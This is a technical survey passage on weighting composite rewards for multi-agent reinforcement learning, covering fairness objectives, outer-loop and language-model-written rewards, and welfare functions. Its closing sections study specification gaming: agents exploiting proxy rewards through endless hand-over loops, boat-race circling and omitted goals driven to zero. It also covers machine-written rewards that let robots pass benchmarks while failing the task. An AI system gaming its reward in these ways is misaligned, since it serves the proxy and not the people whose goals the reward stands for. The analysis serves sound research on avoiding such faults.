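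They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. Of these, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, reasoning that this was the best state, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was fairly good. Under that reward, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking for the whole episode, collecting 0.3 at every step.

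Most participants (83%) judged the states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. The designer of a composite reward can easily make the same mistake. The effect of a 0.1 reward for cleaning a patch of river depends on how many patches an agent can clean in an episode, though 0.1 may look small next to a reward of 1 for an apple.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting. The criterion is loose, because one better result with any of the three is enough, but the finding suggests that people often abandon good rewards for reasons specific to their own set-up.

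A grid search makes the process more orderly by trying a fixed list of weights and keeping the one that scores highest. That score is the search's real objective, which is how Jaques and colleagues' search for a reward-sharing weight could settle on one that left returns very unequal.

The best result from many settings also overstates how good that setting is. Suppose ten weights are equally good and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 apples. If the designer runs each weight once, the highest result will on average be about 15 apples above the true value. Mohamed and colleagues guarded against this by training the chosen setting again from scratch.

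*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that guess-and-check studies may leave several workable rewards that reflect different views of the designer's role in the application. Designers can't settle which view is right by doing more training runs.

### Weights calculated from the game

In small games, a designer can calculate the weight. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how much of their own reward players can keep and still do best by cooperating, whatever the others do. The players agree in advance to keep a share $s$ of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the other players, so the total reward stays the same.

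In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects gains 1, and a player that cooperates gives 3 to the other. Each player keeps a share $s$ of its reward and hands the rest to the other. A player that cooperates therefore gives up the $s$ it would have kept by defecting and receives $3(1-s)$ from the other player's gain. Cooperation is better when $3(1-s) > s$, or $s < 3/4$, so each player has to hand over more than a quarter of its reward.

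With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, defecting against a cooperator raises a player's own payoff by 2 and lowers the other's by 3. Cooperation is then better when $3(1-s) > 2s$, or $s < 3/5$. (The condition against a defector is weaker.) At $s = 3/5$, a player keeps 3/5 of its own reward and receives 2/5 of the other's, so it values the other's reward at 2/3 of its own, the same threshold as for reward sharing.

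The share that players can keep often shrinks as the group grows. If each player's cooperation still produces 3, but split equally among the others, players in a group of $n$ can keep at most $3/(n+2)$ of their rewards. That is 60% for three players, 25% for ten and about 6% for fifty.

If the players form a ring in which each one's cooperation helps only the next player, each can keep 3/4 of its reward in a group of any size, provided it gives the rest to the player whose cooperation it depends on. With equal transfers to all the others, it can keep no more than before, because most of what it gives goes to players that don't affect it.

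For other small games, Willis and colleagues find the transfers with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Write $t_{ij}$ for the share of player $i$'s reward that goes to player $j$, so that $t_{ii}$ is the share it keeps. The program finds

$$\max_{T,\,z}\; z \quad \text{such that} \quad t_{ii} \ge z, \qquad \sum_j t_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_j t_{ji}\left[r_j(C, a_{-i}) - r_j(D, a_{-i})\right] \ge 0 ,$$

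with every share between 0 and 1. The last condition has to hold for every player $i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' moves. It requires that player $i$, after all transfers, gets at least as much from cooperating ($C$) as from defecting ($D$). Five players need 80 of these conditions, and 17 players need over a million. Willis and colleagues' program took 86 seconds for 17 players, and about three times as long for each player added.

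The calculation needs a table of payoffs for every combination of moves, and games like Cleanup and Harvest don't have one. Willis and colleagues leave Markov games to later work. They also assume that helping always raises the group's total, which may not hold in Cleanup if a group collects the most when only some agents clean. Willis and colleagues give a three-player example in which the total is highest when exactly two cooperate. Equal transfers can't solve this game because they treat all players alike and so don't determine which one should defect. Unequal transfers can, but the players have to choose the defector in advance, and each can keep only 3/11 of its reward.

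The guarantee also doesn't cover fairness, because it concerns the group's total, and it holds only for the payoffs used to derive it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a reward-sharing weight of 0.7 is above the threshold of 2/3. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 to 5.5, the threshold becomes 0.83, and the same weight no longer makes cooperation the best move against a cooperator.

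A similar calculation gives an "ethical weight", the smallest weight on an ethical term that makes the most ethical policy optimal. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies. One collects 10 apples and does no cleaning, another collects 9 apples and does 2 units of cleaning, and the third, which the designer wants, collects 5 apples and does 3 units of cleaning.

The designer has to compare the desired policy, here the third, with every alternative. Compared with no cleaning, the third policy loses 5 apples for 3 units, so a weight of 2 is enough to make it score higher. But the three policies score 10, 13 and 11 with that weight, so the agent does best with the middle one. Compared with the middle policy, the third gives up 4 apples for 1 more unit, so the weight has to exceed 4. When other agents are learning too, the apples that each policy brings depend on their behaviour, and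 a sufficient weight can become insufficient as that behaviour changes.

### Weights found by an outer loop

An outer loop automates tuning. A program proposes several rewards, trains agents on each, scores the resulting behaviour, then modifies the best reward and starts again. Willis and colleagues describe two examples from research on cooperation. In one, a genetic algorithm evolves a neural network that supplies the extra reward. In the other, called D3C, the agents learn to play and, at the same time, learn how much of their losses to share with each other.

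D3C is designed to improve the group's result in its worst equilibrium while keeping transfers small. In its published experiments, the agents did not reach the total that fully cooperative policies achieve. One reason, according to Willis and colleagues, is the trade-off between the group's losses and the size of the transfers. D3C learns the weights, but the designer still sets the balance between these two goals.

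Recent systems have a language model write the reward as a short program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on simulated robot tasks. In one example, the method Eureka had a language model write eight rewards for pressing a button and trained a policy on each. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model a record of how each of that reward's terms had changed during training, so that the model could revise it.

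Most of the rewards in this comparison were weighted sums, and in later rounds the language model mainly adjusted the coefficients by trial and error, much as a human designer would. These rounds also brought smaller and smaller improvements.

The loop depends on the score it uses to choose between rewards. Some methods use the benchmark's own score, and others use a model that can interpret images to judge whether the robot has completed the task. Both can be wrong. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether they had completed the task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark on simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but poorly on tasks of assisting patients (0.36) and controlling humanoid robots (0.26).

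Nine of 67 learned humanoid policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and two raters from the research team judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. With only two raters, the study is small, but the force measurement doesn't depend on their opinion.

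*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counts failures of machine-written rewards on 20 robot manipulation tasks. With the Eureka method, 21.2% of rewards gave the agent no useful signal, and 10.4% let it score highly while failing the task. With URDP, the rates were 12.6% and 4.7%. The paper proposes a rival method, so these figures are worth checking independently.

These are single-robot tasks where it is fairly clear what counts as success. In a social dilemma, the outer score would have to be the group's total, an equality measure or a composite, so the designer would face the same problem of choosing weights when defining the outer score. This is already the case in Kumar and colleagues' search for rules, where the outer score is a composite set by hand.

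The difficulty remains even with a single measure. In Escape Room, an outer loop that scored only total reward would give plain reward sharing a score at least as high as that of a reward that made the agents take turns at the lever.

### Adjusting the balance during training

The weights described so far stay fixed while the agents learn. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, by Kim and Sycara, introduces FCGrad, a method that adjusts the balance between individual and group returns at each update. Each agent calculates two gradients, the directions of change in its policy that most quickly raise its own return ($g_{\text{ind}}$) and the group's average return ($g_{\text{col}}$). The gradients conflict if their inner product is negative. If they don't conflict, the agent follows the weighted sum $(1-\beta)\,g_{\text{ind}} + \beta\, g_{\text{col}}$.

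If they do conflict, the agent favours whichever return is lower. When its own return is below the group's average, it removes from its own gradient the part that would reduce the average:

$$g = g_{\text{ind}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{ind}}, g_{\text{col}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{col}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{col}} .$$

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients of the agent's own return and the group's average return are $g_{\text{ind}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{col}} = (-2, 1)$. An equal mix of the two is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which would lower the agent's own return. The formula instead gives $(0.2, 0.4)$, which raises the agent's return and, for a small enough step, leaves the group's average almost unchanged. When the group's average is lower than the agent's return, the update raises the group's average and leaves the agent's return almost unchanged.

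Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in Cleanup, Harvest and a game in which two agents collect coloured coins. They changed each game to give some agents an advantage, for example by starting some of them closer to the apples. The table gives the Gini coefficients of the agents' returns, where lower is more equal.

| Training objective | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
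| Group average | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum of the two gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Coins and Cleanup, an ordinary weighted sum of the gradients achieved most of the reduction in inequality. The rule for conflicts made a larger difference in Harvest, where inequity aversion had the lowest Gini coefficient but poor returns. Each result is an average of only four runs.

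FCGrad also has a weight to choose, $\beta$. Kim and Sycara set it to 0.5 in Coins, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest. Of the values they tested in Harvest, 0.7 to 0.8 worked best. They used the same values for the plain weighted sum as for FCGrad, so the weighted sum might have done better with values chosen for it.

Kim and Sycara prove two results about the method. First, a small enough update never lowers either the agent's own return or the group's average. But the proof considers one agent's policy at a time, so other agents' updates could still lower that agent's return. Second, each agent's expected return converges to the group's average if conflicts keep arising as long as a gap remains. They acknowledge that this condition may fail in practice, partly because $\beta$ affects how often conflicts arise.

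The method also assumes that equal returns are worth a reduction in the total, which can be large. In the paper's coin game, 15 of every 16 coins are green. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If each agent takes only its own colour, the pair earns 1 per coin, and nearly all of it goes to the green agent. For the two to earn the same while collecting every coin, the red agent has to take about 23% of the green coins, which reduces the pair's total to 0.56 per coin. Designers would disagree about whether equality is worth losing 44% of the total.

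### Asking other people

Designers can also ask people to compare behaviours, which avoids asking them for numbers. REvolve, the strongest overall of the six published methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, was designed to select rewards using human preferences. However, people may disagree. The two raters in that paper's study agreed fairly well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). Judgements about fairness could well vary at least as much.

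Knox and colleagues note that driving affects passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers, regulators and others, and that the weight each deserves may differ between regions. They found no established way to measure how well a reward reflects the interests of the people affected.

When people vote on the weights, the result can depend on the rule for combining their answers. The score from earlier, which adds $w$ times the equality measure to the total return, ranks returns of (10, 10, 10, 10) above (30, 6, 6, 6) when $w$ is greater than about 21.3. Suppose five people would choose weights of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 100. If they voted between the two outcomes, the uneven one would win by four to one. But the average of their weights is 27, so a reward that uses the average ranks the even outcome first. A reward that uses the median weight, 10, ranks the uneven outcome first, as the vote does.

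The result also depends on who votes. If the voters are the agents' owners and each wants the highest return for their own agent, three of the four would prefer returns of (12, 12, 12, 0) to (8, 8, 8, 8), and the vote would select an objective that leaves one agent with nothing.

### Testing the weights

A sensitivity analysis checks whether a conclusion depends on the particular weights. For a trained system, the designer has to train new agents for each set of weights, because changing the weights can change what the agents learn. Recalculating the scores of finished runs takes less computation but only shows how the existing behavior would score under other weights. Kumar and colleagues' test of 27 weightings, for example, compared fixed sets of rules, so it can't show which rules the search would have found with other weights.

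The designer should vary the weights together as well as one at a time, since the effect of a fairness weight may depend on how strongly the reward favours cooperation. Each setting needs several training runs, and the designer should report separate outcome measures, such as the poorest agent's return and who did the cleaning. The composite score is a poor basis for comparing settings because its meaning changes with the weights. Booth and colleagues' results suggest repeating at least part of the analysis with a different discount factor, learning rate and algorithm.

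A designer can also test weights before training. Knox and colleagues do this by finding the level of risk at which a risky choice scores the same as a safe one. Suppose a car's reward is 100 for completing a trip, −50 for a trip that ends in a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked score the same on average when two out of three trips end in a crash. For them to score the same at one crash in 10,000 trips, the reward for a trip that ends in a crash would have to be about −1,000,000.

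Knox and colleagues did this for the nine driving rewards that allowed it. None required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest would accept 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

The same test works for fairness. A designer who is indifferent between returns of (10, 10, 10, 10) and (30, 6, 6, 6) has in effect set $w$ to about 21.3. If a choice between two other outcomes implies a very different weight, the formula probably doesn't describe what the designer means by fairness.

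It is unclear how often papers report sensitivity checks. The closest figure is for how many papers report the details other researchers would need to repeat the training with different weights. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. In social dilemma research, Kim and Sycara show the effect of $\beta$ for one of their three games, while Wei and colleagues varied altruism and fairness separately and recorded how each affected the cleaning.

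## What can a weighted sum of goals not express?

A term's weight sets how much one unit of that term changes the total reward. The term's influence on the result also depends on its scale and on how much it varies between policies.

Suppose a score gives efficiency and equality a weight of 0.5 each, and both run from 0 to 1. If the available policies range from 0.2 to 1.0 in efficiency but only from 0.90 to 0.95 in equality, efficiency can change the score by 0.4 and equality by 0.025. Efficiency therefore has 16 times the influence despite the equal weights. A term's effective weight is its weight multiplied by its range across the available policies. A term that never varies, like survival under the peaceful rules in Kumar and colleagues' simulation, has an effective weight of zero.

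The same weight can have different effects in two tasks. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a single-player survival game. One task forbids killing harmless animals, and another forbids cutting more than 8 units of wood per episode. In one set of runs, agents lost 1 point for each of the first few violations. Before this penalty, a violation earned about 2.5 points in the first task and 1.1 in the second, so agents still had a clear incentive to break the first rule but almost none to break the second.

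A goal's effective weight can also change during training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language-model search agents on the quality of their answer, scored from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times their progress in finding the right documents. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a worthless one. But training compares five attempts at a time, and when all five answers score the same, the learning signal comes entirely from the progress bonus.

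Rescaling the terms helps, but it can exaggerate small differences. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers a trained agent by adding a fairness score to its preference for each action, after rescaling the fairness scores to have the same variance in every situation. A fairness difference of 0.01 between two actions in one situation can then have as much influence as a difference of 10 in another.

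When terms in a weighted sum are correlated, the sum counts what they share more than once. Suppose a score adds three terms with equal weights and equal variance. The first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with them. The score then correlates at 0.87 with each of the first two and at 0.46 with the third. Kulshreshtha and colleagues' health score has this problem, since it includes both the number of months a resource lasts and the share of runs in which it lasts all twelve.

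### A compromise that no weights select

Even with perfectly scaled terms, a weighted sum can't select some policies. Suppose a designer can choose between three, scored on efficiency and equality: A (1.0, 0.2), B (0.55, 0.55) and C (0.2, 1.0). With weight $w$ on efficiency and $1-w$ on equality, the scores are

$$S_A = 0.2 + 0.8w, \qquad S_B = 0.55, \qquad S_C = 1 - 0.8w .$$

A scores at least 0.6 when $w$ is 0.5 or more, and C scores at least 0.6 when $w$ is 0.5 or less. One of them therefore beats B, the compromise, under any weights that reward both qualities. Multiplying the two scores ranks B first, because B gets 0.3025 while A and C each get 0.2.

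On a graph of efficiency against equality, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (0.6, 0.6). A weighted sum can only select policies on the outer edge of the plotted points. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) call the set of policies that win for some choice of weights the convex coverage set, which here contains A and C but not B.

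As $w$ rises past 0.5, the best policy jumps from C to A, so a designer who tunes weights by trial and error may wrongly conclude that no compromise exists. A slightly better compromise at (0.61, 0.61) would be the best policy only for $w$ between about 0.49 and 0.51, and a coarse search would probably miss that range.

### Average returns or average welfare

The designer could also alternate A and C from one episode to the next. That gives an average of (0.6, 0.6), which beats B on both measures, although every single episode is either inefficient or unequal. Whether this is better than B depends on when the designer applies the welfare function. Write $\mathbf{G}$ for the list of scores from one episode and $u$ for the function that turns the list into one number:

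$$\text{welfare of average returns} = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]), \qquad \text{average welfare} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})].$$

Researchers call the first "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". If $u$ is the product, alternating gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on the first and beats B. On the second, it gets 0.2 in every episode, so it averages 0.2 and loses to B.

A weighted sum gives the same answer whether one adds or averages first. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that this is why a linear objective reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. For the same reason, a designer who uses a weighted sum can't express a preference between a steady compromise and alternating extremes with the same averages.

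*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends calculating welfare for each run and then averaging it when a single run matters most, and calculating welfare from each agent's average return when a policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. In Harvest, the choice would depend on whether agents can save apples from a good episode for a bad one.

Researchers sometimes mix the welfare of average returns with average welfare. Siddique, Li and colleagues argue that fairness requires the former, but the theorem behind their method concerns the latter. For the welfare function they use, average welfare can't be higher than the welfare of average returns, but the two may rank policies differently.

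### Good averages with bad episodes

An agent that commits one violation in each of ten episodes has the same average as an agent that commits ten in one episode and none in the other nine. A weighted sum can't separate them. Singh and colleagues tested what happens when the objective can. Their score for an episode with game return $R$ and $v$ violations is

$$u = g(v)\,R - v ,$$

where $g$ is close to 1 while $v$ is within a set limit and close to 0 above it. With a limit of one violation, an episode with a return of 34 scores 34 with no violations, about 33 with one and about −2 with two.

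They compared this with a weighted sum and with a limit on the average number of violations. All the methods reached about the same trade-off between average return and average violations, but the distribution of violations differed. The table shows results from the task that forbids killing harmless animals.

| Objective | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
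|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 kill in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 kills | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum result looks worse than it should because that agent had a higher return, and in this game a higher return comes with more killing. Singh and colleagues instead say that the higher return means the comparison favors the weighted sum. The agent killed about 1.8 times as often per step as the agent in the first row. Another weighted-sum agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes. The first two rows are a cleaner comparison and differ only slightly. The difference was larger in the wood-cutting task (1.14 violations against 3.73), although one training run collapsed. Each setting had only three runs.

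With several agents, good averages can hide a lack of coordination. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which agents race for one prize in each episode. An agent that arrives alone gets all of it, and if everyone arrives together, nobody gets anything. The best outcome is for agents to take turns. Trained agents often scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a measure of how evenly they shared the total reward, but 34% to 74% below agents that acted at random on one measure of turn-taking.

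Neither average welfare nor equality of average returns can distinguish turn-taking from long winning streaks. If one agent wins the first 50 episodes and another wins the next 50, their average returns are equal, just as they would be with perfect turn-taking. Average welfare is also the same, because every episode has one winner in both cases. A designer who wants turn-taking has to score groups of consecutive episodes.

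In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that a designer may need to score outcomes over several periods at once. In their example, three workers share three toxic tasks, and harm depends on the daily dose, the monthly dose and the long-run average. Agents trained on each month's welfare rotated the workers, which kept each one's dose near the monthly threshold of 400. Agents trained on the welfare of long-run averages gave the least experienced worker the worst exposure, as did agents trained on the product of the daily, monthly and long-run scores.

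These differences may come more from the training methods than from the criteria. The monthly score adds up an S-shaped function of each worker's dose, so once a worker is far over the threshold, more exposure barely lowers the score. Putting the least experienced worker on the most toxic task every day scores nearly 2 out of 3, while keeping every worker's dose at 400 scores 1.5. The agents that rotated workers therefore did not find a schedule that scores higher under their own objective.

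### Other forms of objective

The table shows which of the three policies each rule selects, and what each rule selects if the designer can also mix A and C across episodes in any proportion.

| Rule | From A, B and C | If mixing is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.6$ | A | A |
| Product of average scores | B | A and C equally often |
| Average product per episode | B | B |
| Most efficient with average equality of at least 0.5 | B | A in 62.5% of episodes |
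| Most efficient with equality of at least 0.5 in every episode | B | B |
| Strict priority to equality | C | C |

Nonlinear welfare functions, such as the product, can select B, but they are harder to optimise because the best action can depend on the returns so far. Siddique, Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent can add 1 to either of two returns. The fairer choice is to raise the second if the returns so far are 10 and 2, but the first if they are 2 and 10. The agent therefore has to observe the running totals as well as the current state. In a multi-agent game, each agent would need to know everyone's totals.

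With that information, a designer can reward each step by how much it changes the welfare of the running totals. These changes add up to the welfare of the whole episode, so ordinary learning algorithms can optimise average welfare. With discounting, however, the changes no longer add up to that amount. Singh and colleagues found that the resulting error lowered return by about 3 points in the animal task.

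Maximising the welfare of average returns needs a different method. Standard algorithms use the Bellman equation to split a long problem into single steps, which fails when the objective isn't a sum. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, instead optimise how often a central controller takes each action in each state. Every agent's expected return is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so finding the fairest policy becomes a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The method requires positive rewards and few enough states to handle, though they also give an approximate method for larger problems.

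Under a constraint, the policy has to meet a limit, such as average equality of at least 0.5, and maximise something else within it. The designer has to choose the limit, and there may be no policy that meets it. A limit on the average also permits episodes with low equality. The mixture in the fourth row of the table meets this limit with an average of 0.5, but equality is only 0.2 in most episodes.

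A method that starts with constraints can also end up using a weighted sum. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025) simulates lending, healthcare and education with several agents. It starts with limits on the gaps between groups, then replaces those limits with penalties whose weights the user chooses, so the limits no longer appear in the formula. In the three-policy example, maximising efficiency plus $\beta$ times equality selects A when $\beta$ is below 1 and C when it is above 1, but never B, the best choice under the original limit.

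Under strict priority, the designer ranks the goals, and a lower goal only breaks ties. This needs no weights, but it is extreme. If equality ranks first, a policy with equality of 1.0 and efficiency of 0.2 beats one with equality of 0.99 and efficiency of 1.0. A threshold softens the rule by giving equality priority only until it reaches, say, 0.5. Singh and colleagues' objective works this way, with the number of violations in place of equality. The designer must still choose its settings, including the limit and the penalty for each violation.

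The designer can also keep a vector of separate scores, one for each goal, and choose between policies later. This helps only if B is among the candidates. A search that tries many weights finds only A and C. A list of every policy that no other policy beats on all goals includes B, but it may become very long.

Siddique, Li and Cao claim that the convex coverage set is enough even for the generalised Gini function. This is true only if mixtures are allowed. With weights of 2 on the lower score and 1 on the higher, B scores 1.65, while A and C each score 1.4. An equal mixture of A and C scores 1.8 when the weights are applied to its average scores.

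Keeping rewards separate also lets a designer change the objective after training. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, Siddique, Li and colleagues took agents trained to maximize the total population and steered them toward balancing the two species. The populations became more even than under agents trained for fairness from the start, and the total stayed competitive.

### Is a single reward enough?

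In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising one cumulative number can account for many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations and aversion to risk. They treat methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. The reply "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021) disputes this.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating single rewards with weighted sums. Rewarding each change in welfare gives the agent one number per step, but it can still express the product, a limit within each episode or a threshold. The shortcomings of weighted sums are therefore not an argument against single rewards in general.

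But a single reward for each episode can't express every ranking of policies. Whatever scores a designer gives A, B and C, alternating A and C has an average score halfway between those of A and C, so it can never beat both. The product of average returns does rank it above both. This fits a formal result by Subramani and colleagues (2024), cited by Mertens and colleagues, that objectives based on average returns can express every ranking of policies that average welfare can express.

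A single reward can still work if the designer treats two episodes as one longer episode and rewards the product of their average scores, provided the agent remembers the first episode. The designer then has to decide how many episodes to group together, which is again a choice about the period over which fairness matters.

A single reward is practical because it works with standard algorithms and always gives a definite ranking, but the designer has to settle the trade-off before seeing what the agents can achieve. In the three-policy example, a designer might reasonably want to know that B exists before deciding how much efficiency to give up for equality.

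## How does a learning agent game a composite reward?

A designer who fixes a trade-off before training can get it wrong or leave something out. The agent may then find a policy that scores well on the composite reward but badly on the true objective, which is called specification gaming.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a test. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and under the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

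$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. Suppose the designer of a reward for Cleanup cares only about apples, but the reward is the number of apples picked plus 0.1 per cleaned cell. A group that picks 40 apples and cleans 20 cells scores 42. A group that picks 35 apples and cleans 100 cells scores 45, so this reward is hackable.

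### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values it less. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the owner's values, though two plans can tie under one measure and not the other.

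That safety disappears once the robot can act at random, as learning agents usually do during training. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans anything else. It scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true objective. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true objective. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although it does worse on the true objective.

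Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't avoid this. If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the designer still has to find it.

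The proof covers a single agent, finitely many states and rewards that add up over steps. The theorem doesn't cover an equality measure computed on final returns, because that measure doesn't add up over steps, but the definition still applies.

By this standard, nearly every composite reward is hackable, including one with a slightly wrong weight, so hackability alone is a poor guide to danger. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because a pair of policies can make a reward hackable even if training would never come across them or the true objective falls by a negligible amount.

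A wrong weight can do only limited damage. If the weight on a term is off by $\delta$ and the term can vary by at most $R$ between policies, the best policy under the proxy earns at most $\delta R$ less true reward than the truly best policy. For example, if the reward gives 0.15 points per cleaned cell when it should give 0.1, and a group can clean between 0 and 200 cells, the loss is at most 0.05 × 200 = 10 points.

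This limit assumes that one learner, or a team with one shared reward, finds the best policy. It fails when each agent has its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma with reward sharing, lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.6 crosses the threshold of 2/3 and makes exploitation stable.

### What happens to a goal left out of the sum

Omitting a goal from the reward gives it a weight of zero, so the error equals the full weight it should have had. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the harm this can do. In its model, a person values several qualities of the world that compete for limited resources, but an agent receives a reward for only some of them.

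Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer cares about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. Resources limit the sum of the squares of the four qualities to 100. Suppose no quality can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 of each rewarded quality and 7 of each omitted one, then raises the two rewarded qualities together.

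| Each rewarded quality | Each omitted quality | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and the true objective rise together, so a designer who checked the system then would find nothing wrong. The true objective peaks at 20 and ends below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every quality omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. While any of an omitted quality remains, the agent can give some up and use the resources for more of a rewarded quality. They also show that the loss can exceed any bound if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quality can fall very low. The first condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of a quality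 brings less benefit for the resources it takes.

In a grid game, most quantities can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. The scarce resource is usually an agent's time. Messages and gifts nearly disappeared under Kumar and colleagues' evolved rules, which fits the model, since each used up a turn and the score didn't reward them. But the prediction depends on competition for resources, so it doesn't cover messages in the follow-up study, where they no longer used up a turn.

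### A hand-over loop

Omission isn't the only way in. An agent can also collect a bonus that the designer meant as encouragement, and collect it indefinitely.

Suppose two agents have to carry an object to a goal. Finishing takes ten steps and pays 5. The designer adds a cooperation term that pays 0.1 for each hand-over, and the agents can manage one hand-over every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, passing the object back and forth for ever and going straight to the goal are worth

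$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 5.03 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 4.52 .$$

The agents get more reward by repeating hand-overs and never finishing the task, even though each hand-over gives only a fiftieth of the reward for finishing. Cooperation, as measured by the composite reward, remains excellent throughout.

Small changes to the set-up make finishing the better choice. With a bonus of 0.08, the loop is worth 4.02, less than finishing. With a discount factor of 0.98, the loop is worth 2.53 and finishing is worth 4.09. With the original numbers, the loop is better only in episodes of at least about 230 steps, so a designer who tests the reward in 200-step episodes and then lengthens them could introduce the fault without changing the reward.

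*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses the same kind of fault in an example with three states. An agent leaves the starting state with probability $\varepsilon$ at each attempt and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to a goal with a reward of $M$, then return to the start. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.19 per step. If the designer uses a proxy that gives a reward of 1 at the intermediate state to encourage progress, the agent earns 1 per step on the proxy by staying there and about 0.21 by moving on, so it stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible.

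According to the paper, two features make a task vulnerable to gaming: the valuable outcome is hard to reach again soon, and some intermediate state is easy to occupy or revisit but worth little in itself. The hand-over task has both, because the object reaches the goal only once and the agents can pass it as often as they like.

Trained agents have learned similar loops. The paper describes a boat-race game in which the agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same targets without completing the lap. In another case, an agent steering a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to a goal and learned to ride around the goal indefinitely. Pan and colleagues mention a Pong agent that hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. Its reward was learned from data, so the fault wasn't a hand-set bonus.

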